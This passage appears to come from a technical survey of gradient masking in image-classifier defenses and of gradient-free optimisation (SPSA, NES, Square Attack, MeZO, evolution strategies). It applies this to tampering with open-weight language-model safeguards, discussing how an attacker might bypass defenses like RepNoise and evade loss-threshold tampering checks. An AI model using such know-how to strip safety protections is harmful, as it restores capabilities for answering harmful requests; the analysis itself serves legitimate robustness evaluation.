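Stochastic gradients come from defenses that make random choices, such as resizing each image by a random amount. The gradient from one run poorly predicts the gradient from the next, so the attacker averages gradients over many runs.

Exploding or vanishing gradients arise when a defense adds a very long computation, such as an optimization loop that cleans up the image before classification. The attacker can rewrite the problem in terms of new variables that always produce images the loop would not change, and then skip the loop when computing gradients.

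*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) defines masking more broadly to include gradients "combined with a poorly conditioned Hessian", meaning that the curvature is far greater in some directions than in others. SpecDef would count as masking under this definition, but loss values still might not help an attacker, because extreme curvature affects them too.

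### Nine defenses from one conference

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Their developers had claimed that all nine were robust against attackers with full access to the model, though none had a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the researchers broke six of these completely and the seventh partly, within the limits each original paper had set.

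One of the seven defenses, thermometer encoding, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. The attack in the original paper left accuracy at 50 percent, and BPDA cut it to zero. Accuracy under a defense that randomly resized and padded images fell from 32.8 percent to zero once the attackers averaged over the randomness. Accuracy under PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to move each image toward more typical ones, fell from a claimed 46 percent to 9 percent. The attack on Defense-GAN succeeded only partly, working on 45 percent of images.

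The two defenses that didn't obfuscate gradients both used adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the robustness claimed for either.

None of these attacks used gradient-free search. The attackers had full access to the model, so they could usually find the part that interfered with the gradient and replace it.

### Attacks that only query the classifier

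Gradient-free attacks began as a response to a different problem, that of an attacker who can send images to a classifier but can't see its weights. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, estimated the gradient one pixel value at a time:

$$\hat g_i=\frac{f(x+he_i)-f(x-he_i)}{2h}.$$

Here $f$ is the attacker's loss, $h$ is a small number and $e_i$ changes only the $i$-th value. The method needs two forward passes per value. Inception-v3, a classifier for the large photo collection ImageNet, has 268,203 input values per image, so estimating a full gradient would take 536,406 passes. ZOO therefore updates only 128 values at a time. For large images, it also searches over changes on a coarse grid of 32 by 32 pixels, which it enlarges to full size.

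On MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photos), ZOO nearly matched a leading gradient-based attack. It always caused an error, and it produced the specific wrong label the attacker chose in 98.9 percent of attempts on MNIST and 96.8 percent on CIFAR-10. On Inception-v3, it caused errors on 88.9 percent of images, compared with 100 percent for the gradient-based attack, and took about 20 minutes per image. Chen and colleagues also chose a deliberately hard task, making Inception-v3 label a bagel as a grand piano. This took 260 minutes, and the attack failed when they didn't begin with a coarse grid.

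Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, changed all the pixels at once. Their attack uses natural evolution strategies (NES), which estimate the gradient from $n$ pairs of noisy images:

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[F(x+\sigma u_i)-F(x-\sigma u_i)\big]\,u_i .$$

Each $u_i$ is a random Gaussian direction, $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise, and $F$ is the probability of the label the attacker wants. The sum gives positive weight to directions that raise this probability and negative weight to directions that lower it. On 1,000 ImageNet images, the attack produced the chosen label 99.2 percent of the time with a median of 11,550 queries, about one forty-sixth of the number needed to estimate a single gradient pixel by pixel.

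Gradient-free search worked even when the classifier returned only its top label. Ilyas and colleagues built a smoother score by measuring how often the classifier still returned the desired label after they added random noise to the image. They succeeded on 90 percent of images, but the median number of queries rose to 2.7 million.

These two studies show that search by loss values can work with hundreds of thousands of variables. Their classifiers had no defenses, so the results don't show whether it works against masking.

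### Gradient-free search against defended classifiers

In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) used gradient-free search to test whether defended classifiers were robust. They define a model's "obscurity" to an attack as the gap between the model's true worst-case loss and the loss that the attack can find. Their search method, SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), nudges every pixel up or down at random and measures the difference in loss, much as NES does.

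| Defense | Data | Accuracy in the earlier type of test (%) | Accuracy under the new attack (%) | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 75 | 10 | SPSA |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet | 15 | 0 | SPSA |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 36 | 1 | Averaged gradients |
| Denoising network | ImageNet | 75 | 0 | PGD through the whole model |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 47 | 51 | SPSA |

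SPSA accounted for only two of the four broken defenses. Earlier tests of both had used adversarial examples made for the undefended classifier, so part of the improvement probably came from attacking the defended system directly. Repaired gradients also worked on both. Athalye and colleagues reduced PixelDefend's accuracy to 9 percent at almost the same pixel limit, and they broke JPEG compression by treating it as the identity on the backward pass. Search also took much more computation, so Uesato and colleagues tested PixelDefend on only 100 images instead of their usual 1,000. They describe gradient-free optimizers as orders of magnitude less efficient than gradient-based ones.

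SPSA did slightly worse than PGD against adversarial training, and the images on which only SPSA succeeded made up just 0.2 percent of the total. This is some evidence that adversarial training made the classifier more robust rather than just hiding its weaknesses.

Uesato and colleagues also compared three gradient-free methods on an undefended ImageNet classifier. When each method averaged 256 estimates per step, SPSA and NES cut accuracy to 29 and 30 percent, while ZOO, without its shortcuts for large images, left it at 72 percent. With 8,192 estimates, SPSA and NES cut accuracy to 0 and ZOO cut it to 10 percent. Changing all the variables at once, as SPSA and NES do, worked better but required averaging many estimates.

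### Random search and AutoAttack

SPSA and NES still follow an estimated gradient, so a misleading loss surface can trap them too. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce et al., 2019) does not estimate gradients. It repeatedly recolors a randomly placed square of the image, keeping each change only if the loss improves, and shrinks the squares over time.

The Square Attack paper tested the method on an MNIST classifier already known to mask gradients when the attacker's limit is on the total size of the change rather than on the change to each pixel. At one such limit, the gradient-based attack PGD left accuracy at 36.0 percent even after 100 restarts, while a single run of Square Attack cut it to 2.4 percent. Three other gradient-free attacks left it at 32.4, 75.8 and 94.9 percent. Two of these did much worse than PGD, so avoiding backpropagation was not enough to beat it.

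Much of Square Attack's efficiency comes from changing pixels in square blocks. On an ordinary ImageNet classifier, it needed 73 queries on average, compared with 401 for a version that scattered the same number of changed pixels and chose the sign of each change independently. Andriushchenko and colleagues attribute this to the networks' filters, which respond to small patches of neighboring pixels.

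*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) then combined Square Attack with three gradient-based attacks to form AutoAttack, a fixed set of tests proposed as a minimum for any new defense. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than originally reported for all but one of 49 models without random components.

On CIFAR-10, Square Attack was usually weaker than the gradient-based attacks. A standard adversarially trained model kept 53.1 percent accuracy against it and 44.3 percent against the best gradient-based attack. A defense by Xiao and colleagues was a clear exception. Square Attack cut its accuracy to 20.4 percent, while the best gradient-based attack cut it only to 32.3 percent. The paper proposing the defense had reported 52.4 percent.

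In other cases, gradient-free search revealed a weakness, and an attack with a better gradient then lowered accuracy further. One model by Atzmon and colleagues kept 79.7 percent accuracy against PGD with the usual cross-entropy loss and 48.0 percent against Square Attack. The classifier's predictions were so confident that almost every entry of the gradient had rounded to zero. Croce and Hein switched to a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the outputs, and PGD then reduced accuracy to 41.2 percent. For a defense by Pang and colleagues, the same three accuracies were 89.5, 35.8 and 0 percent.

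### A test for masking

An attacker with the gradient can do anything an attacker without it can. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) bases a diagnostic on this: gradient-free attacks should almost always do worse than gradient-based ones, both on average and on each image. If they do better, this is strong evidence of gradient masking, and the evaluator should look at the images involved and improve the gradient-based attack.

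The reverse doesn't hold, because a defense can also defeat gradient-free search. Carlini and colleagues say randomized models are the most common reason such search fails. In Croce and Hein's tests, one randomized classifier kept 78.6 percent accuracy against Square Attack but only 48.8 percent against a gradient-based attack. Because of the randomness, Croce and Hein averaged each of Square Attack's comparisons over 20 forward passes, which was so slow that they cut the attack from 5,000 steps to 1,000.

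A small win for search can also just mean that the gradient-based attack needed more effort. On a well-known robust MNIST model, Square Attack lowered accuracy to 88.6 percent, while the best gradient-based attack in AutoAttack lowered it only to 90.6 percent. But the best published gradient-based attack on that model reached 88.1 percent, slightly better than the 88.3 percent that Andriushchenko and colleagues reached with 50 restarts of Square Attack.

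Gradient masking still occurs in newer defenses. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) attacked defenses that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it, to try to remove adversarial changes. PGD had no effect on a defense that used a compression model called Hyperprior. Accuracy was 78.7 percent without the attack and 78.8 percent with it. Replacing Hyperprior's gradient with random numbers made little difference, so the gradient carried almost no useful information. When the researchers trained a second network to imitate Hyperprior and used the second network's gradients on the backward pass, accuracy fell to 1 percent.

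Compression models that fill in realistic detail were harder to break. One of them, CRDR, kept 19.2 percent accuracy after 400 PGD steps at the same pixel limit. Räber and colleagues argue that this robustness isn't gradient masking, mainly because the true gradients gave the strongest attack or came close to it. They also found that the loss around an image varied about six times as much with CRDR in place as with the classifier alone. A gradient-free attack would be a natural check for masking, but they report none. Their "black-box" attack uses gradients from the undefended classifier.

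### From pixels to weights

In tampering, the attacker changes the weights instead of the inputs. The success of gradient-free attacks against shattered gradients doesn't carry over directly, because published weight-level defenses leave backpropagation accurate. The plateaus that RepNoise seems to create are closer to vanishing gradients and overconfident outputs. An attacker with open weights can also inspect and modify the whole model, as the people who repaired gradients could, so gradient-free search has to compete with those repairs.

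The number of variables favors the defender. A model with eight billion weights has about 30,000 times as many variables as an Inception-v3 image, and ZOO's method would need 16 billion forward passes for one gradient. Random directions reduce the cost of a step but make it less accurate. If an attacker averages $n$ small random perturbations of $d$ variables, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is typically about

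$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{n+d}} .$$

With 8,192 perturbations, this is 0.17 for the image and 0.001 for the language model. The image attacks also used shortcuts, such as coarse grids and squares, that relied on how images and classifiers work. A weight search would need comparable structure in the loss, such as a loss that changes much in only a few directions.

The limit on how far each pixel can change made the search easier in one respect, because successful changes tend to push pixels to the limit and the attacker mostly has to find a sign for each one. An attacker searching over weights also has to find how far to move. On balance, though, having no limit helps the attacker, who can leave the region of weights where a defense works. Harmful and capable models exist outside that region, since an unprotected model with the same architecture is one, but how much searching it takes to reach one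 is an open question.

The amount of compute an attack takes matters much more for open-weight models than it did for images. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defense is no more robust if breaking it takes ten seconds instead of one, but developers of open-weight safeguards are trying to make tampering take more compute. A defense that masked gradients and so forced attackers into a search requiring a thousand times as much compute would count as broken in the image literature, but it could still be useful for open weights. However, an attacker needs to alter the weights successfully only once, because the altered model answers many harmful requests and anyone can copy it. An image attack typically has to start again for each new image.

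The search is harder when the attacker targets a whole range of behavior. An image attacker usually gets an exact loss for a single image, but a weight attacker has to estimate the loss from a sample of requests and answers, and the difference between two candidates can be smaller than the sampling error. Scoring both candidates on the same examples removes much of this noise, but the one that scores better may still do worse on other requests. Gradient-free attacks have done poorly against randomized classifiers, which suggests that noise could seriously hinder the search.

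The need to keep the model's general ability also favors the defender. An image attacker doesn't change the classifier, so random movement within the pixel limit does no lasting harm, but random changes to the weights can damage the model. A weight attacker can add a penalty for lost ability to the score, and earlier work has pursued two goals at once, although with gradients. Uesato and colleagues faced a detector that caught 99.7 percent of ordinary adversarial examples, and they reduced the detection rate to zero by optimizing for both a wrong label and a natural-looking image. A gradient-based tamperer can use such a penalty too, while a gradient-free one needs extra forward passes on ordinary text to score each candidate.

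## Finite-difference fine-tuning from SPSA to MeZO

The finite-difference method now used on language models descends from SPSA, which J. C. Spall published in 1992 and Uesato and colleagues later used against image defenses. In 2023, MeZO, a memory-saving form of SPSA, fine-tuned language models with up to 66 billion weights. It took many more steps than Adam but far fewer than classical theory would suggest, probably because of the curvature of the loss.

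### The two-point estimator

Let $\theta$ be the list of a model's $d$ weights. The method draws a random direction $z$, with one independent standard normal number per weight, and measures the loss at $\theta+\sigma z$ and $\theta-\sigma z$ for a small $\sigma$. Like NES with a single pair of perturbations, it estimates the gradient as

$$\hat g=\frac{L(\theta+\sigma z)-L(\theta-\sigma z)}{2\sigma}\,z .$$

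The fraction is a single number, the slope of the loss along $z$. Multiplying it by $z$ gives an update for every weight.

The loss from the first toy model, $\tfrac12(a-1)^2+\tfrac12(b-1)^2$, has a true gradient of $(-1,-1)$ at $a=b=0$. With $\sigma=0.1$ and a random draw of $z=(1.2,\,-0.5)$, the loss is 0.93845 at $(0.12,\,-0.05)$ and 1.07845 at $(-0.12,\,0.05)$. The difference is $-0.14$, and dividing by 0.2 gives a slope of $-0.7$. Multiplying this slope by $z$ gives the estimate $(-0.84,\,0.35)$, which has the wrong sign for $b$. A step with a learning rate of 0.1 still lowers the loss, from 1 to about 0.955, because the change in $a$ lowers it more than the change in $b$ raises it. A second draw, $z=(0.3,\,1.1)$, gives $(-0.42,\,-1.54)$. The average of the two estimates is $(-0.63,\,-0.595)$, which points in almost exactly the same direction as the true gradient.

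### What the estimate equals on average

Averaged over all possible draws, the estimate is exactly the gradient of the smoothed loss, $L_\sigma(\theta)=\mathbb E[L(\theta+\sigma z)]$, which is the average loss over random perturbations of the weights. To see why, write this average as an integral over the perturbed weights $w$:

$$L_\sigma(\theta)=\int L(w)\,p_\sigma(w-\theta)\,dw,$$

where $p_\sigma$ is the Gaussian density with standard deviation $\sigma$. Only the density depends on $\theta$, and differentiating it multiplies it by $(w-\theta)/\sigma^2$, which is $z/\sigma$. So

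$$\nabla L_\sigma(\theta)=\frac1\sigma\,\mathbb E\big[L(\theta+\sigma z)\,z\big]=-\frac1\sigma\,\mathbb E\big[L(\theta-\sigma z)\,z\big].$$

The second equality holds because $z$ and $-z$ are equally likely. Averaging the two expressions gives $\mathbb E[\hat g]$. This argument does not require differentiating $L$ itself, so it also applies to a loss with flat steps and jumps.

The smoothed loss differs from the original, so the gradient estimate is biased. For a smooth loss with Hessian $H$, the smoothed loss is approximately $L+\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\operatorname{tr}(H)$, where the trace $\operatorname{tr}(H)$ is the sum of the eigenvalues of $H$. The bias shrinks with the square of $\sigma$, and it is zero on a quadratic loss because the trace is the same everywhere. For a single weight $a$ with loss $e^a$, the true slope at zero is 1 and the smoothed slope is $e^{\sigma^2/2}$, which is 1.65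 at $\sigma=1$ and 1.005 at $\sigma=0.1$.

Rounding limits how small $\sigma$ can be. If each loss value carries an error of up to $\delta$, the estimated slope can be off by up to $\delta/\sigma$. Suppose a computer rounds the toy model's loss to three decimal places. With the first draw and $\sigma=0.001$, the two losses round to 0.999 and 1.001, which gives a slope of $-1$ instead of $-0.7$. With $\sigma=0.0001$, both losses round to 1.000 and the estimate is zero.

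If no curvature exceeds $\ell$, smoothing can raise a convex loss by as much as $\ell d\sigma^2/2$, according to *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work. This bound grows with the number of weights $d$, so a perturbation that is tiny for each weight can still blur the loss considerably when there are billions of them.

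### How large a step can be

Noise is usually a bigger problem than bias. With a small $\sigma$, the estimate is close to $(g\cdot z)\,z$, where $g$ is the true gradient. The expected squared length of this vector is $(d+2)|g|^2$. For a model with eight billion weights, the estimate is typically tens of thousands of times as long as the gradient, and almost all of that length is noise. An optimizer has to take small steps to keep the noise from raising the loss.

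How small depends on the curvature in the directions the noise takes. On a quadratic loss, a step of size $\eta$ changes the loss from $f$ to

$$f-\eta\,(g\cdot z)^2+\frac{\eta^2}{2}(g\cdot z)^2\,z^\top Hz .$$

For Gaussian $z$, the average of $(g\cdot z)^2$ is $|g|^2$, and the average of $(g\cdot z)^2 z^\top Hz$ is $\operatorname{tr}(H)|g|^2+2g^\top Hg$. The expected loss after the step is therefore

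$$f-\eta|g|^2+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\Big(\operatorname{tr}(H)\,|g|^2+2\,g^\top Hg\Big).$$

Exact gradient descent has the same first two terms, but its last term is only $\tfrac{\eta^2}{2}g^\top Hg$. The trace appears because the noise spreads over every direction, so the curvature in each direction contributes.

The worst case is a gradient that lies along the direction of greatest curvature, $\lambda_{\max}$. The expected loss then falls only if

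$$\eta<\frac{2}{\operatorname{tr}(H)+2\lambda_{\max}},$$

compared with $2/\lambda_{\max}$ for gradient descent. The ratio of the two limits is $r+2$, where $r=\operatorname{tr}(H)/\lambda_{\max}$ is the effective rank. In the toy model both curvatures are 1, so $r$ is 2 and the slowdown should be fourfold. The formula gives an expected loss of $1-2\eta+4\eta^2$, which is 0.75 at the best step size. One exact gradient step can bring the loss from 1 to zero, so the random step achieves a quarter as much.

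The number of weights affects the formula only through the trace. For a model with a million weights, if the loss has curvature 1 in every direction, the effective rank is a million. If the curvature is instead 1 in ten directions and one millionth in the rest, the trace is about 11, and the random method is only about 13 times slower than gradient descent.

The one-step limit is also nearly right for long runs, in which noise accumulates. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Zeroth-Order Optimization at the Edge of Stability* that the largest step size at which the weights stay, on average, within a bounded distance of the minimum of a quadratic lies between $2/(\operatorname{tr}(H)+2\lambda_{\max})$ and $2/\operatorname{tr}(H)$. When they trained small image classifiers with gradient descent, the largest eigenvalue rose and settled near $2/\eta$, whereas with the two-point method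 the trace settled slightly below $2/\eta$. When they raised the step size partway through a run, the loss spiked, the trace dropped sharply, and training then continued in a flatter region.

Averaging over $n$ random directions per step reduces the slowdown to $(r+n+1)/n$. But each step then takes $2n$ forward passes, so the total number of passes is proportional to $r+n+1$, which is lowest at $n=1$. Averaging still helps an attacker who can run many copies of the model in parallel finish sooner.

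### The classical bounds

Older theoretical results were much less favorable. On a convex loss with curvature at most $\ell$, gradient descent starting at distance $R$ from the minimum gets within $\epsilon$ of the lowest loss in a number of steps proportional to $\ell R^2/\epsilon$. Gasnikov and colleagues report that the two-point method needs about $d$ times that many loss evaluations. The best accelerated versions of the two methods differ by the same factor.

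A cleverer algorithm can't generally avoid this. Any method that uses only exact loss values needs on the order of

$$d\,\min\!\big(d,\ \sqrt{\ell R^2/\epsilon}\,\big)$$

evaluations on the hardest loss in this class. When each evaluation uses a random sample of data, as in language-model training, *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (2013) gives a similar answer for convex losses of limited slope. With two evaluations per sample, the necessary number of steps is proportional to $d/\epsilon^2$, and with only one it is proportional to $d^2/\epsilon^2$. Taken at face value, these results would rule out fine-tuning billions of weights this way.

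However, these are worst-case results. The hardest losses are those in which very many directions matter, and extra structure can make the problem easier. In one example from Gasnikov and colleagues, the factor falls from $d$ to about $\sqrt d$ when the sum of the absolute changes needed in the weights is small, not just the straight-line distance. Low effective rank is another such structure.

### MeZO as an algorithm

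Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, set out to use the two-point estimator on large language models without needing more memory than running the model requires. The obstacle was $z$ itself, which has as many entries as the model has weights, so storing it would double the memory. Computers produce random numbers from a starting value called a seed, however, and the same seed always produces the same numbers. MeZO stores the seed and regenerates $z$ whenever it needs it. Each step goes as follows:

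1. Pick a batch of training examples and a seed.
2. Generate $z$ from the seed, add $\sigma z$ to the weights, and measure the loss.
3. Generate $z$ again, subtract $2\sigma z$, and measure the loss on the same examples.
4. Generate $z$ a third time and add $\sigma z$, which restores the original weights.
5. Divide the difference between the two losses by $2\sigma$ to get the slope.
6. Generate $z$ a fourth time and subtract the learning rate times the slope times $z$.

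In practice, changing a whole weight matrix at once is faster but needs enough extra memory to hold the largest matrix, which is 0.86 GB in a model with 66 billion weights. The seeds and slopes also form a complete record of the training. For a run of 20,000 steps on that model, the record takes less than 0.1 MB, and anyone with the original weights can replay it without the training data or any forward passes.

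### The 2023 experiments

Most of the tests used OPT, a family of text-generating models from Meta. Malladi and colleagues trained the 13-billion-weight version on 1,000 examples of each of 11 tasks, with 20,000 steps for MeZO and 625 for Adam. One version of MeZO trained all the weights, another trained small added matrices (LoRA), and a third trained a short artificial prefix. The table gives their results for six tasks as accuracy, except for SQuAD, which is scored by overlap with the correct answer.

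| Task | No training | Best version of MeZO | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie-review sentiment (SST-2) | 58.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 59.0 | 73.8 | 77.1 |
| Inference from a passage (CB) | 46.4 | 69.6 | 83.9 |
| Meaning of a word in context (WiC) | 55.0 | 61.1 | 70.1 |
| Cause and effect (COPA) | 80.0 | 88.0 | 79.0 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD) | 46.2 | 84.7 | 84.9 |

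The best of three versions of MeZO came within one point of Adam or beat it on seven of the 11 tasks. The version that trained all the weights did so on six, so choosing the best of three slightly overstates MeZO's performance. MeZO was far behind Adam on CB and WiC. It also improved OPT models with 30 and 66 billion weights, though the researchers didn't train those with Adam for comparison.

The experiments also covered RoBERTa-large, an older model with 350 million weights that fills in missing words. With 512 examples per class and 100,000 steps, MeZO reached 93.3 percent on movie-review sentiment and 78.3 percent on MNLI, a test of inference between sentences. Adam reached 93.9 and 84.4 percent with the same number of examples and 1,000 steps.

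When MeZO maximized accuracy directly, RoBERTa-large reached 92.7 percent on sentiment classification, almost as high as with the ordinary loss. On TREC, a task of sorting questions into six types, it reached only 68.6 percent, compared with 94.3 percent with the ordinary loss. Small changes to the weights often leave accuracy on a batch unchanged, so the two forward passes often give no information about which way to change the weights.

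Fine-tuning the 13-billion-weight model took 26 GB of memory with MeZO and 316 GB with Adam. A single 80 GB graphics processor could train a model with 30 billion weights using MeZO, but only 2.7 billion using Adam. These comparisons favor MeZO somewhat, because the researchers left out gradient checkpointing, a standard technique that saves memory by storing fewer intermediate results and recomputing the rest. *On-Device Fine-Tuning via Backprop-Free Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) estimates that, with checkpointing, memory for intermediate results typically grows with the square root of the number of layers rather than in direct proportion to it.

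Whether MeZO saves time depends on the hardware. On the 30-billion-weight model, a MeZO step took 5.9 seconds on one processor, and an Adam step took 45.6 seconds on eight. At these speeds, a full run takes about 33 processor-hours with MeZO (20,000 steps) and 63 with Adam (625 steps). However, much of Adam's time went on communication between processors. On a 1.3-billion-weight model, which fits on one processor with either method, the steps took about the same time, so a full run would take four and a half hours with MeZO and about eight minutes with Adam.

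Counting operations removes the effect of hardware from the comparison. MeZO ran two forward passes per step on batches of 16 examples, for a total of 640,000 example passes. Adam processed 5,000 examples forward and backward. A backward pass usually takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so Adam's total was equivalent to about 15,000 forward passes. MeZO therefore used roughly 40 times as much computation. An attacker with enough memory for backpropagation would face about the same increase by avoiding it on an ordinary, undefended model.

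### Pretraining, prompts and the Hessian

A factor of 40 is far smaller than 13 billion, and Malladi and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text. They presented each task as a sentence to complete. For example, they followed a movie review with "It was" and a blank, which the model had to fill with "great" or "terrible". Predicting that word is close to what the model learned in pretraining, so they assume that the model has, in effect, already trained for many steps on the new task, and that the loss around its weights therefore has a low effective rank.

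A short comparison on RoBERTa-large supports the first part of this explanation. Without prompts, accuracy fell from 89.6 to 51.9 percent on sentiment, from 65.1 to 34.8 percent on a three-way inference task, and from 66.7 to 19.5 percent on TREC. The lower scores are all close to guessing. MeZO can refine what a model can nearly do already, but it did very little when the task looked unfamiliar. This matters for safeguards because some defenses try to make the harmful task unfamiliar.

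Indirect evidence also supports a low effective rank. Training only a small set of added weights took about as many steps as training all of them, whereas it should have been far faster if the number of weights set the speed. Reducing the noise in ways that ignored the Hessian didn't help. Averaging over four or 16 directions brought no consistent gain for the same number of forward passes, and rescaling the perturbations by the estimated gradient size in each layer halved accuracy on TREC.

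Malladi and colleagues assume that a single matrix with an effective rank of at most $r$ bounds the Hessian from above throughout a region around the current weights. The radius of this region is proportional to $d$, because a random step can be much longer than a gradient step. This assumption is stronger than requiring the Hessian to have a low effective rank only at the current weights. If the steeply curved directions change across the region, the bounding matrix has to cover all of them, and its trace grows.

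Nobody measured this for the models in the experiments. The researchers say the measurement would take too much computation and rely on earlier studies of neural networks, which found a few large eigenvalues and a bulk close to zero. They treat the number of large eigenvalues as an upper limit on the effective rank, which holds only if the bulk is exactly zero. If ten eigenvalues equal 1 and eight billion equal one millionth, the bulk adds 8,000 to the trace, and the effective rank is about 8,010 instead of ten. Three years later, Gasnikov and colleagues still call effective dimension a hypothesis about why MeZO works.

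The observed step counts can't show whether the theoretical slowdown is accurate. MeZO took 32 times as many steps as Adam on OPT and 100 times as many on RoBERTa-large, but the researchers chose these numbers in advance, and MeZO was often still improving when it stopped. The theoretical slowdown is also relative to plain gradient descent, whereas the experiments compared MeZO with Adam.

### Variants since 2024

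Since then, most work on MeZO has tried to get more from each forward pass. One idea is to choose the random directions better. Fine-tuning gradients tend to have low rank, meaning that the gradient of a large weight matrix is close to a product of two thin matrices, but MeZO's Gaussian noise has no such structure. LOZO, which Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Zeroth-Order Fine-Tuning for Language Models with Low-Rank Structures*, introduced, perturbs each weight matrix by $\sigma UV^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ are thin random matrices with $\rho$ columns. The estimate for that matrix is

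$$\frac{L(\theta+\sigma UV^\top)-L(\theta-\sigma UV^\top)}{2\sigma}\cdot\frac{UV^\top}{\rho}.$$

A single such estimate is about as noisy as MeZO's, since its expected squared length is still roughly the gradient's squared length times the number of weights. The advantage has to come from combining several steps. LOZO draws a new $U$ at every step but keeps $V$ for several steps, so the optimizer explores one small set of directions before moving to the next. Keeping $V$ fixed also means that momentum, a running average of past updates, takes little memory to store.

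RoZO goes a step further and chooses the directions to suit LoRA, which writes the change to a weight matrix as a product $BA$ of two thin matrices. Song and Li (2026), in *RoZO*, perturb the model only in directions that small changes to $B$ and $A$ can produce. After each update, they project the result back so that the total change keeps its low rank, and they adjust the perturbation and step sizes as training proceeds. They compared the methods on the same 11 tasks as in the MeZO experiments, again with the 13-billion-weight OPT model:

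| Method | Average of 11 tasks | CB | WiC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeZO | 68.8 | 66.1 | 59.4 |
| LOZO | 70.6 | 69.6 | 60.8 |
| RoZO | 71.5 | 69.8 | 61.3 |
| Adam | 72.5 | 84.1 | 70.1 |

RoZO nearly closes the average gap, partly because Adam does badly on two tasks. The large gaps on CB and WiC remain.

Changing how the optimizer uses its estimates has also brought modest gains. *AdaMeZO* (2026) imitates Adam without storing Adam's running averages, and improves on MeZO's accuracy with RoBERTa-large by an average of 1.2 points. *On Adaptivity in Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) finds that plain two-point descent performs strongly when its step size is well tuned. The paper also proposes an adaptive method, MEAZO, which tracks just one extra number and mainly helps by tolerating a poorly chosen step size.

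Momentum helps less with the two-point method than with exact gradients. Song and colleagues show that a momentum setting of $\beta$ multiplies the two-point method's step limit by about $1-\beta$ when the trace is much larger than the top eigenvalue. At $\beta=0.9$, the limit falls to about a tenth, which cancels the roughly tenfold increase in each update's total effect from momentum. With exact gradients, the same setting nearly doubles the limit.

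*GRZO* (2026) uses the batch of examples to reduce the variance, more so with larger batches, and outperforms MeZO across models and tasks. *Understanding Clipping In Zeroth-Order Optimization* (Gollapudi, Bertino and Oh, 2026) limits how much any one example can contribute to the measured slope. On SNLI, a three-way inference task, this raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 80.9 percent to about 83 percent. But the loss was higher with clipping, at 0.70 compared with 0.45, because clipping gives less weight to examples that are hard to fit. A tampering test that relies on the loss falling below a threshold could therefore miss an attack of this kind that had already changed the model's answers.

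The largest reported savings in time come from perturbing fewer layers. A substantial share of each MeZO step goes to generating random numbers and adding them to billions of weights. *Universally Empowering Zeroth-Order Optimization via Adaptive Layer-wise Sampling* (2026) introduces AdaLeZO, which learns during training which layers affect the loss most and concentrates the perturbations on them. On LLaMA and OPT models, it ran 1.7 to 5.1 times as fast as earlier zeroth-order methods without losing accuracy. If MeZO needs close to forty times Adam's computation, as estimated from the OPT experiments, an attacker would still need several times Adam's computation even after a fivefold saving.

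## Evolution strategies and random weight perturbation on large language models

MeZO measures the loss along one random direction and then updates the weights. An evolution strategy (ES) scores a population of randomly perturbed copies of the model before each update, while random weight perturbation makes no updates and keeps the best copies. Since 2025, researchers have made both methods work on language models with billions of weights, mostly on tasks the models could already do to some extent. Researchers disagree about how much the perturbations add to a model's abilities and how much they reduce its general ability.

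### Scoring a population

Let $\theta$ be the weights and $R$ any score for which higher is better. One round of basic ES has four steps:

1. Draw $N$ perturbations $\epsilon_1,\dots,\epsilon_N$, each with one standard normal number per weight.
2. Score each changed copy, $R_i=R(\theta+\sigma\epsilon_i)$, where $\sigma$ sets the size of the change.
3. Subtract the population's mean score from each $R_i$ and divide by the standard deviation. This gives the normalized score $Z_i$.
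4. Average the perturbations, weighted by these normalized scores, and add the result to the weights:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}Z_i\,\epsilon_i .$$

The number $\alpha$ is the step size. Suppose four copies answer 2, 4, 4 and 6 questions correctly. The mean is 4 and the standard deviation is about 1.41, so the normalized scores are $-1.41$, 0, 0 and 1.41. The model moves toward the fourth copy and away from the first, and the other two have no effect. Scores of 42, 44, 44 and 46 would produce the same update. *Center-of-Mass Interpretation of Evolution Strategies* (2026) treats each copy as a particle whose mass is its score, so the model moves toward the population's center of mass.

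### How ES relates to two-point fine-tuning

If the copies come in mirrored pairs, $\theta+\sigma\epsilon$ and $\theta-\sigma\epsilon$, each pair contributes its difference in score multiplied by $\epsilon$, which is MeZO's estimate up to a constant. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* that evolution strategies and MeZO are then algebraically identical if they use the same score and perturbations. Without mirroring, they still agree in the limit of a large population, where both follow the gradient of the smoothed loss. Normalizing the scores mainly changes the step length.

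In practice, users of ES score tens of copies or more per update, and often let each copy write a complete answer, then check whether it is right. Tiny perturbations rarely change such a score, so $\sigma$ has to be large enough to change some answers. Mirrored pairs also help much less in this setting. Subtracting their scores cancels much of the noise when both copies are scored on the same fixed text, but when each copy writes its own answer, the texts soon diverge. Ba and colleagues found no advantage from pairing on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

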